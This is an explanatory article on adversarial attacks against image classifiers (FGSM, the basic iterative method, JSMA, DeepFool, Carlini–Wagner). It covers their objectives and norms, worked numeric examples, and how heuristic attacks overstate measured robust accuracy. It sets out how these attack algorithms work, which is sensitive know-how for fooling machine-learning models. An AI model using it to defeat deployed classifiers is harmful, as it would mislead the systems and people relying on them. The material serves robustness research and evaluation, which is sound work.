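# How FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks find different adversarial examples, and what this does to robustness measurements

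## What an adversarial example is and what an attack looks for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term, altered a set of photographs so that the classifier AlexNet labelled every one of them "ostrich". The changes are so faint that *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) prints them magnified tenfold. The weakness is older than deep learning. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists demonstrations from 2004 on spam filters that were linear classifiers, about the simplest models in use.

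An attack is an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples. Four well-known attacks are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Given the same model and photograph, they generally return four different images, because they have different objectives, distance measures and stopping rules. This matters mainly because researchers also use attacks to measure robustness. They run an attack on a model, count the images that the model still classifies correctly, and publish the count as the model's robustness.

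### The classifier and the attacker

To a classifier, an image x is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. From these numbers the model computes one score zₖ for each class k, called a logit, and its answer is the class with the largest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The loss L(x, y) is a number that measures how badly the model does on x when the correct class is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. This loss is close to zero when p_y is close to one, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

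Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and measures how the loss changes with the image. The input gradient ∇ₓL gives one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The decision boundary is the surface where the classifier's predicted class changes. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) defines it as the set of points where two classes tie for the largest output. An attack has to move the image across this boundary.

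These attacks assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients. Few real attackers know that much, and NIST acknowledges that the assumption is very strong. Researchers make it to test a system against the worst case. They have repeatedly published defences that they had tested against weak attackers, and others have then broken those defences with stronger attacks.

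### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation δ is the adversarial example minus the original image. Four measures of its size are in common use:

- ℓ0 counts the features (here, pixel values) that change at all.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, Σ|δᵢ|.
- ℓ2 is straight-line distance, √(Σδᵢ²).
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, max|δᵢ|.

Researchers call ℓ0 a norm, although strictly it is not one, because doubling a perturbation leaves its ℓ0 size unchanged. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) notes that attacks tend to produce denser perturbations as the norm goes from ℓ0 to ℓ∞. An ℓ0 attack typically changes a few pixels heavily, while an ℓ∞ attack changes nearly every pixel slightly. The budget ε is the largest perturbation size allowed. A common setting for colour images is ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞, which lets every pixel value move by up to 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale.

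Probably none of these measures matches what a person would call a small change. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, call the choice of distance a difficult question but use ℓ1 and ℓ∞ for consistency with earlier work, and most of the field has done much the same.

### The adversarial region

For an image x that a model classifies correctly, a norm and a budget ε define a ball containing all points within distance ε of x. Under ℓ∞, this ball is a cube. The adversarial region is the set of points in the ball that have valid pixel values and that the model misclassifies. It can be empty, a sliver in one corner, or several separate pieces. The region depends only on the model, x, the norm and ε, and an attack either returns a point from it or fails to find one.

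A single adversarial example proves that the model is not robust at x, but a failed attack does not always prove that it is robust. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) distinguishes exact attacks, which find the nearest adversarial example or establish that none exists within ε, from heuristic attacks, which don't guarantee this. All four attacks named above are heuristic when the target is a neural network, so when one fails, there may be no adversarial example within ε, or the attack may have missed one.

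Exact attacks take a lot of computation because the problem they solve is inherently hard. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether an ℓ∞ adversarial example exists is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers, which are networks built from sums, multiplications by constants and the function max(x, 0). No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem quickly. This is a worst-case result, and particular networks can be much easier.

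Researchers can test the attack itself. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a version of the defence that is vulnerable by design and running the same attack on it. If the attack finds no adversarial examples there either, its failure on the original defence is poor evidence of robustness.

Robust accuracy has the same problem across a whole test set. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the percentage of images that the model classifies correctly and keeps classifying correctly under every perturbation within ε. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers report the percentage that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack. Missed adversarial examples can only raise that percentage, so measured robust accuracy is an upper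 bound on the true figure.

The bound can be close or loose. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) used classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to compare PGD, an attack that takes many gradient steps, with a solver that can prove a region contains no adversarial examples. For a network trained to withstand ε = 0.1 under ℓ∞, PGD gave a robust accuracy of 95.89%, and the true value was 95.62%. For a network of the same architecture trained for ε = 0.4, PGD gave 60.78% and the true value was 51.02%, so PGD overstated robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points. PGD was far more likely to miss adversarial examples when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the ball.

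Measured robustness also depends on how many steps the attack runs. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended classifier of ImageNet photographs, whereas some images can take thousands. If the attack stops after a hundred steps, those images are counted as robust.

Even the true robust accuracy is an average over images. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that a figure of 90% at ε = 4/255 gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. Since the figure already allows for failures, one more adversarial example does not refute a published robust accuracy. It would refute a certificate, which guarantees that a particular input has no adversarial example within a stated distance.

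### Two search problems

Most attacks tackle one of two optimisation problems. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and seeks the greatest error within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack seeks the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to: the model's answer at x + δ is not y

In both the fixed-budget and minimum-norm families, x + δ must remain a valid image. A targeted attack looks for an image that the model assigns to one chosen class, rather than to any wrong class. FGSM is a fixed-budget attack, while DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack are minimum-norm attacks.

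Solving the second problem gives more information about each image. If the nearest adversarial example lies at distance d, the image is robust for budgets below d but not above it. These distances, measured over a test set, give the robustness curve, which is robust accuracy at every ε. A single run of a fixed-budget attack gives one point on that curve.

The fixed-budget problem also differs slightly from what robust accuracy measures. It maximises the loss, whereas robust accuracy counts errors, and with three or more classes the point with the highest loss may still be classified correctly. Suppose that at one point in the ball the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.34 and two wrong classes 0.33 each. The classification is correct, and the cross-entropy loss is 1.08. At another point, the correct class gets 0.45 and a wrong class gets 0.55, so the classification is wrong,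 but the loss is only 0.80. An algorithm that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would choose the first point over the second, and could report failure even though the second is an adversarial example.

### A classifier with three features

Both problems have exact solutions when the classifier is linear. Take an input with three features, x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.5), and let the score

f(x) = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.9

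be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the only other class. Then f = 2.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 1.4, and the answer changes when f falls below 0. With the weights collected as w = (4, −2, 1), a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ = 4δ₁ − 2δ₂ + δ₃. It causes an error if and only if w·δ is below −1.4, a special case of a condition that *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves for all two-class linear classifiers.

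Under ℓ∞, every feature can move by ε while the total distance stays at ε, so all of them should move by that amount, each in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. The score then falls by 4ε + 2ε + ε = 7ε. Setting 7ε = 1.4 gives a distance of 0.2, and the perturbation (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2) lands on the boundary.

The ℓ2 norm measures the straight-line length of the perturbation, and the score falls fastest along −w. A step of length ε in that direction lowers it by ε√(16 + 4 + 1) = ε√21. The distance is therefore 1.4/√21, about 0.306, and the perturbation is −(1.4/21)w, or (−0.267, +0.133, −0.067). Features with larger weights, ignoring sign, change more.

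If only one feature may change, it should be x₁, which has the largest weight. It has to fall by 1.4/4 = 0.35, which gives the perturbation (−0.35, 0, 0). Changing x₂ or x₃ alone is not enough within the range from 0 to 1. Raising x₂ to its maximum brings f to 0 but not below, and lowering x₃ to its minimum leaves f at 0.9. The same perturbation is also the smallest under ℓ1, because a given total change lowers f most when all of it goes to the feature with the largest weight. Under ℓ0 the solution is not unique, since lowering x₁ all the way to 0 also changes only one feature.

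All three perturbations bring f to 0, and the slightest extension crosses the boundary. Their sizes in each norm are:

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2) | 3 | 0.600 | 0.346 | 0.200 |
| (−0.267, +0.133, −0.067) | 3 | 0.467 | 0.306 | 0.267 |
| (−0.35, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 |

The divisors 7, √21 and 4 are the norms ‖w‖₁, ‖w‖₂ and ‖w‖∞ of the weights. Each is the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm of w as the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has size at most 1, which is the most that one unit of perturbation can change the score. ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. In general, ℓp is dual to ℓq when 1/p + 1/q = 1, and the ℓp distance from x to a flat boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖q. *Provable Robustness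 of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) starts from this formula.

The dual norm also gives the largest change in score possible within a fixed budget. Lecture notes from MIT show that under ℓ∞ the best perturbation moves each feature by ε according to the sign of its weight and shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁. With ε = 0.3, the attack ends at the corner (0.3, 0.6, 0.2), where the score is 1.4 − 0.3 × 7 = −0.7. Jung and Szyller apply the same expression to neural networks, replacing w with the gradient of the logit difference, to estimate how low the score can go within the budget.

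At ε = 0.3 under ℓ∞, a fixed-budget attack returns the corner, where the correct class has a probability of 0.33. A minimum-norm attack stops just past (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), where that probability is barely under 0.5. Each point correctly solves its own attack's problem, and both lie in the same adversarial region, which fills about 3.3% of the cube around x. An attack that tried ten random points in the cube would miss this region about seven times in ten, and the input would wrongly appear robust. Under ℓ2 with the same ε, no adversarial example exists because the boundary is 0.306 away.

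Attacks follow gradients because random search gets worse as the number of input features, d, grows. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) showed that for linear classifiers, random ℓ2 noise has to be longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor of order √d to change the classification. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, √d is 28.

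### Why curved boundaries separate the algorithms

A linear classifier has one weight vector, so the gradient gives the shortest direction to the boundary from any input. In a neural network, the gradient changes from place to place. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) uses the parabola x₂ = x₁² as a boundary. An input at (0, 2) lies inside the parabola and has the score f = x₂ − x₁² = 2. The gradient there is (0, 1), so the linear formula places the boundary 2 units away, straight down at (0, 0). That point is on the boundary, but the nearest boundary points under ℓ2 are (1.22, 1.5) and (−1.22, 1.5), only 1.32 away. An attack that follows the gradient from the input therefore finds a perturbation about 50% longer than necessary. A better algorithm would reach one of the two nearest points, and which one could depend only on a small random change to the starting point.

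Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues observe that the smallest ℓ2 perturbation always meets the boundary at a right angle. In the parabola example, the longer path to (0, 0) does too, so checking the angle can only show that a perturbation is not the smallest. Many of DeepFool's perturbations fail this check. DeepFool also tends to overshoot the boundary. The same researchers' variant, SuperDeepFool, addresses the same minimum-norm problem but also corrects the perturbation's direction. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the median ℓ2 size was 0.15 for DeepFool, which used 14 gradient computations, and 0.10 for SuperDeepFool, which used 32. Reading these medians as distances to the boundary would make the same model seem a third less robust under SuperDeepFool.

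When the boundary is curved, there may also be no fixed factor for converting distances from one norm to another. In the three-feature example, where the boundary is flat, the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is 0.65 times the ℓ2 distance for every input, so both norms rank inputs in the same order. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* constructs points that all lie at ℓ2 distance 1 from a parabola but at various ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances, so no single factor converts between the norms.

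A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces joined together, so the dual-norm formula applies inside the piece that contains x. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* shows that the formula's result can be trusted when the decision boundary is at least as close to x as the edge of that piece. Otherwise, the nearest adversarial example may lie in another piece with different weights, which can't be determined from the gradient at x.

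The curvature of real decision boundaries depends on where it is measured. Franceschi and colleagues cite evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat along random directions, while Bell cites work that found highly curved regions. These findings are compatible, since a few curved directions among thousands would seldom show up in a random slice. But attacks do not move in random directions, so flatness in random slices is only limited evidence that the boundary is flat where attacks cross it.

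Exact solvers can measure how far an attack's result is from the true minimum, at least on small networks. Carlini and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on an MNIST classifier with about 20,000 weights and then searched for the provably nearest adversarial example. Under ℓ∞ the exact search finished in 38 of 90 cases, and in those the attack's perturbation averaged 0.042, compared with 0.038 for the true minimum. In many instances the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than what the attack had found. The attack missed it because gradient descent settled in a local minimum, a point that no small step improves although a better one exists elsewhere. A small initial push towards the true nearest example was enough for the attack to reach it, but random pushes did not help much.

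Combining attacks brings the measured distance closer to the true minimum. Marro and Lombardi ran seven heuristics, including random noise, and kept the nearest adversarial example any of them found. The resulting ℓ∞ distances were on average 4.1% too large on MNIST and 2.2% too large on CIFAR-10. Although the networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, the comparison took some 45,000 core-hours.

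## FGSM, the one-step attack (2013–2016)

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found their adversarial examples with a slow minimum-norm attack. They wanted the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that makes a network assign an image x to a chosen wrong class t. That problem is hard to solve directly, so they turned the condition on the class into a penalty. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the result as

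minimise c‖x′ − x‖₂² + L(x′, t) over images x′ with pixel values from 0 to 1

The first term keeps x′ close to x, and the second falls as the probability of class t rises. A large value of the constant c keeps x′ so close to x that the network's classification doesn't change, while a small value lets x′ reach class t but moves it further than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem for a series of values of c and keeps the closest image that the network classifies as t. Researchers usually call the attack L-BFGS, after the general-purpose optimiser that finds each solution by using recent gradients to estimate how the function curves.

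*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that L-BFGS, run on a laptop, took more than 2 seconds per image on a small MNIST network and more than 50 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network. At 50 seconds per image, attacking the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take almost six days.

Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise fooled their networks far less often than their attack did, even when the noise was much larger, yet the attack succeeded near virtually every image. They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples occupy pockets that have extremely low probability but lie close to every image, as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the analogy with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers and gets every irrational number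 right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any random test, even though there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every input. The analogy doesn't explain why a network would learn such a strange rule, and Szegedy and colleagues could only point to the high non-linearity of deep networks.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

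Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because they are easier to train, and even a linear model can have adversarial examples if it has enough input dimensions. If this is right, an attacker can treat the loss as a linear function of the image and solve the fixed-budget problem with a formula.

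Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL(x, y). The linear approximation of the loss near x is

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

This is the linear problem of the previous section, with gᵢ in place of the weights. Under ℓ∞ the best perturbation moves every feature by ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ, which raises the approximate loss by ε‖g‖₁. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

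FGSM needs only one gradient computation. On the networks where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed both FGSM and L-BFGS, FGSM took 10 to 180 milliseconds per image, and L-BFGS took at least 140 times as long on each network.

The formula is exact for two-class logistic regression, such as the three-feature classifier, because the loss depends on a single linear score and always rises as that score falls. With three or more classes, the formula is only approximate even when every logit is linear, because the gradient mixes the classes' weight vectors in proportions that depend on the current probabilities, which shift as the image changes.

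### Why many small changes add up

If a linear model has n features and its weights have average size m, the FGSM perturbation changes its score by εmn. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, if every weight has size 0.1 and ε is 0.25, the score changes by 0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6. If each pixel instead moves up or down at random, a perturbation of the same ℓ∞ size typically changes the score by only 0.25 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.7, because most of the effects cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output. In their best-known demonstration, moving each input value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier.

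Tanay and Griffin found the argument unconvincing. The score also grows with n, provided the weights and pixels keep their usual sizes, so extra dimensions need not help the attacker. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of features by 51, and trained a linear classifier on each version. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. Enlarging the digits is an unusual way to add dimensions because it adds almost no new information, but it shows that higher dimension alone is not enough to make a classifier easier to fool.

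Linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples either. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of image with random noise in the left half and a solid right half, black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise, so its answer changed only when the shade of the right half changed enough that a person would also have changed their answer. They argue that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary lies close to the data, which can happen when it tilts along directions in which the training images hardly vary.

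### Error rates on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST at ε = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. That is a large budget for colour photographs, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and people can still read the altered digits.

| Model | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
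| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The softmax classifier has linear logits. Each unit of a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions, while an RBF network gives a class high probability only near a particular point. The maxout network's confidence shows that FGSM had usually pushed the digits far past the decision boundary, since no class can have a probability above 50% at the boundary.

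The error rates fall as the models become less linear, as the linear explanation predicts. But FGSM relies on a linear approximation, so it should also miss more adversarial examples on less linear models. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the 10.6% of digits that the maxout network still got right were robust at ε = 0.25. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses the drop in accuracy under FGSM to measure how linear a model is, with a larger drop indicating a more linear model, while someone measuring robustness would interpret the same drop as a weakness.

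### What FGSM returns

FGSM moves every feature by exactly ε, except where the gradient is zero or where the attacker clips the result to keep pixel values valid. A blank MNIST pixel, for example, already has the value 0 and can't go lower. Without these exceptions, the output is always a corner of the ℓ∞ cube around x. For an MNIST digit, the cube has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and FGSM computes one of them. With n features, the perturbation has an ℓ2 size of ε√n, or 7 for MNIST at ε = 0.25, regardless of how far x is from the decision boundary.

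FGSM takes a single step without searching for the decision boundary or checking whether the model misclassifies the result. Carlini and Wagner write that it was designed "to be *fast*, rather than optimal", and its perturbations are often larger than necessary. For each of four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the smallest ε at which FGSM caused errors on 90% of the images. The resulting ℓ∞ perturbations were about two to three times as large as those from an ℓ∞ version of DeepFool. Part of this gap comes from using one ε for the whole dataset, which gives easy images as large a perturbation as difficult ones. On some datasets, FGSM could not fool the network on every image even with a very large ε.

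### Overshooting

FGSM can fail at a large ε because its single step can jump over an adversarial region. Suppose a classifier with two features is wrong only inside a disc of radius 0.2 centred on (0.5, 0.5), and its loss rises steadily towards the centre. From the input (0.2, 0.3), both features must increase to approach the centre, so FGSM returns (0.2 + ε, 0.3 + ε). This point is inside the disc when ε is between about 0.12 and 0.38. At ε = 0.4, FGSM returns (0.6, 0.7), which is beyond the disc and classified correctly. The input then counts as robust at ε = 0.4, although it has an adversarial example at a distance of about 0.12.

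Measured accuracy under a one-step attack can rise with ε, although true robust accuracy cannot, since a larger ball contains every point of a smaller one. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports an example using Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Under a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class with the lowest probability, accuracy rose from 27.2% at ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale, to 29.5% at ε = 16. With 50,000 test images, the difference is too large to be chance, and overshooting is the likely cause. Under FGSM itself, the classifier's error rate stayed between about 63% and 69% as ε increased from 2 to 32.

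Overshooting is most extreme in some models trained on FGSM examples. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a new decision boundary that forms along the FGSM direction, so small perturbations work better than large ones. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) shows that the loss in such a model peaks in the middle of the perturbation budget. An FGSM test at the full ε would make such a model look far more robust than it is.

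### Broad regions instead of pockets

For a given image, changing ε moves the FGSM output along a straight line (ignoring clipping). Goodfellow and colleagues followed this line for one MNIST image of a 4 and plotted a maxout network's ten logits. The logits changed almost linearly with ε over long stretches, and once ε was large enough, the network misclassified the image over wide ranges. Adversarial examples therefore filled contiguous parts of the line. If they lay in small pockets, they would appear only at isolated points.

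One line from one image is weak evidence of how wide the region is in other directions. The error rates are broader evidence, because an attack that computes a single point per image, without checking whether it is misclassified, would be unlikely to succeed 89% of the time if adversarial examples were confined to tiny pockets.

Transfer is also hard to explain if adversarial examples lie in pockets, since there is no obvious reason for separately trained models to have pockets in the same places. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a maxout network and tested them on other models. When a softmax classifier also got an example wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for an RBF network. They inferred that models trained on the same task learn similar weights, and that the direction of a perturbation therefore matters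 more than its exact endpoint. Any sufficiently large perturbation that points partly along the gradient should fool the model. They said this explains a significant proportion of the shared errors, but not all of them.

Later work contradicts the strict form of the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where the line from an image to its FGSM example passes from one linear piece of the network to another, and found that it crosses many pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction. This rules out exact linearity, although a function with many slight bends can still be close to a straight line. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) treats classifiers as linear within a single small step, but takes the higher success rates of multi-step attacks as evidence that they are not entirely linear over longer distances. *Feature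 Averaging* (2024) notes that approximate linearity has theoretical support in networks with random weights, but those networks are untrained.

Researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that they come from networks packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, this set spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. They argue that a set this large passes close to every image, which is almost the reverse of the earlier view that adversarial examples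 lie in pockets.

### The basic iterative method

If the gradient changes along the way, an obvious remedy is to recompute it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM with a small step α:

x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

After each step, Clip resets any pixel that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the range 0–255, to the nearest allowed value. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. That is enough for every pixel to reach the edge of its allowed range, and each step requires one gradient computation.

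Unlike FGSM, BIM can change direction. In the disc example, with ε = 0.4 and steps of 0.08, it moves from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.28, 0.38) and then to (0.36, 0.46), which is inside the disc. The next step reaches (0.44, 0.54), where the second feature has passed the centre and its gradient has changed sign. BIM then alternates between (0.52, 0.46) and (0.44, 0.54), both inside the disc, and neither feature ends more than 0.32 from its starting value.

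Kurakin and colleagues saw similar behaviour on photographs, where BIM's perturbations were finer than FGSM's and did not always end on the surface of the ℓ∞ cube. The attacker can also choose when to stop, so the same update rule can return quite different adversarial examples. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* that stopping at the first error leaves the image just past the boundary, while further steps push it deeper into the wrong class.

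The extra steps made the attack stronger, but not uniformly. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues attacked four Inception networks at ε = 16, and FGSM caused errors on 62% to 70% of images while BIM caused errors on 73% to 79%. Raising ε from 2 to 16 helped BIM only a little, lowering the measured robust accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 from 31.4% to 25.9%. When they changed only the objective, aiming for the least likely class with the same step size and number of steps, that increase in ε lowered accuracy from 23.3% to 0.7%.

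BIM's adversarial examples were also more fragile. Kurakin and colleagues printed images attacked at ε = 16 and photographed them with a phone. The model recovered the correct answer for 12.5% of FGSM's adversarial examples and 40.4% of BIM's, though each test used only 102 images. The gap was smaller for transfer between models: of the adversarial examples that fooled one Inception v3, 56% of FGSM's and 46% of BIM's also fooled a second copy trained from a different random start. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the network they are run on. But BIM fooled the first network more often, and across all attacked images the second network's error rates were almost equal, at 52% for FGSM and 51% for BIM.

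## JSMA and DeepFool (2015)

FGSM and BIM change almost every pixel a little. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) and DeepFool, both from November 2015, produce very different images. JSMA changes few pixels but pushes each to its limit, while DeepFool looks for the shortest ℓ2 path across the decision boundary. Both use the derivatives of the model's outputs directly, so neither needs a loss function. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues express them as two rules for turning the same matrix of derivatives into a perturbation.

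### The Jacobian

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues designed JSMA to alter as few features as possible. They expected this to help with inputs such as malware files, which are harder to alter than images.

FGSM's gradient has one number per pixel. The Jacobian keeps the classes separate. It is a matrix with one row per class and one column per feature:

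Jₖᵢ = ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ

Each entry of the Jacobian is the rate at which the logit of class k changes as feature i increases. For an MNIST classifier, the Jacobian has 10 × 784 = 7,840 entries. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that the computation needed for the matrix grows with the number of features times the number of classes, so each step of JSMA or DeepFool can take considerably more computation than a step of an attack that follows the gradient of a single loss.

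Papernot and colleagues illustrated the idea with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs, each rounded to 0 or 1. Its output was 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43), although both points round to (1, 0), where the correct answer is 0. The derivative with respect to the second input spikes sharply near these points and is small when either input is close to 0. An attacker can therefore use the derivatives to find where a small change will have a large effect.

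### JSMA's saliency map

JSMA is a targeted attack. For a chosen wrong class t, it gives every feature a score, called its saliency, that estimates how useful it would be to raise that feature. The score combines two numbers from the Jacobian:

αᵢ = ∂zₜ/∂xᵢ

βᵢ = the sum of ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ over all classes k other than t

The saliency of feature i is −αᵢβᵢ if αᵢ > 0 and βᵢ < 0, and zero otherwise. These conditions require the target's logit to rise and the sum of the other logits to fall as the feature increases. JSMA reverses both inequalities when it attacks by lowering features instead.

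Both conditions are necessary because logits, unlike probabilities, can all rise at once. Probabilities add up to 1, so if JSMA used them, βᵢ would always equal −αᵢ, the second condition would follow from the first, and the saliency would be αᵢ². Papernot and colleagues used logits because softmax produces extreme derivatives, which made their saliency maps less accurate.

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so JSMA scores pairs of pixels, adding their α values and their β values. Suppose pixel p has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and pixel q has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Alone, p fails the second condition and q fails the first. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which meets both conditions and gives a saliency of about 26.6.

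The search over pairs limits the attack to small images. An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels. A 299 × 299 colour image, the size Inception v3 takes, has about 36 billion pairs of pixel values, and JSMA would have to compare them at every step. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) describes JSMA as unable to scale to ImageNet.

### Step size and stopping rule

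At each step, JSMA computes the Jacobian at the current image, finds the pair of pixels with the highest saliency, and changes both by θ. Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1, which turns both pixels fully on whatever their starting values. Smaller steps changed more pixels before the attack succeeded. After changing a pair, JSMA removes both pixels from the search, so it can't undo a change that turns out to be unnecessary. The number of pixels it changes is therefore an upper bound on the true ℓ0 distance.

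JSMA stops when the model assigns the image to class t, when it runs out of pixels, or when it reaches a cap on the share of pixels changed. Papernot and colleagues set this cap at 14.5%, which allows 56 steps of two pixels each, or 112 pixels in total.

The three-feature classifier shows the effect of a full-size step. Its score, f = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.9, equals 1.4 at the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.5), and the predicted class changes when f falls below 0. Suppose the correct class has the logit f/2 and the wrong class −f/2, and JSMA lowers one feature at a time. Features x₁ and x₃ qualify, with saliencies of 4 and 0.25, so JSMA lowers x₁ to 0, which reduces the score to −1.0. Changing one feature is the minimum under ℓ0. JSMA lowered x₁ by 0.6 when just over 0.35 would have been enough, but ℓ0 doesn't measure the size of a change.

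If JSMA can only raise features, it fails on the same input. Only x₂ qualifies, and raising it to 1 brings the score to exactly 0 without crossing the boundary. The attack then stops, although an adversarial example exists just over 0.2 away under ℓ∞.

### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues used JSMA on 30,000 MNIST digits, aiming each at all nine wrong classes. It reached the target class in 97.10% of these 270,000 attempts, and successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or 32 out of 784. Each attempt took less than a second. Raising the cap on changed pixels above 14.5% barely increased the success rate, which suggests that many of the remaining failures came from the search rather than the cap, though Papernot and colleagues did not test this.

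The success rate depended heavily on whether the attack raised or lowered pixel values. In a smaller test of 9,000 attempts on the same kind of digits, lowering them succeeded only 64.7% of the time. Papernot and colleagues suggest that erasing parts of a digit leaves the network with less information on which to base a wrong classification. The images are also mostly blank, so the attack has far fewer pixels to lower than to raise.

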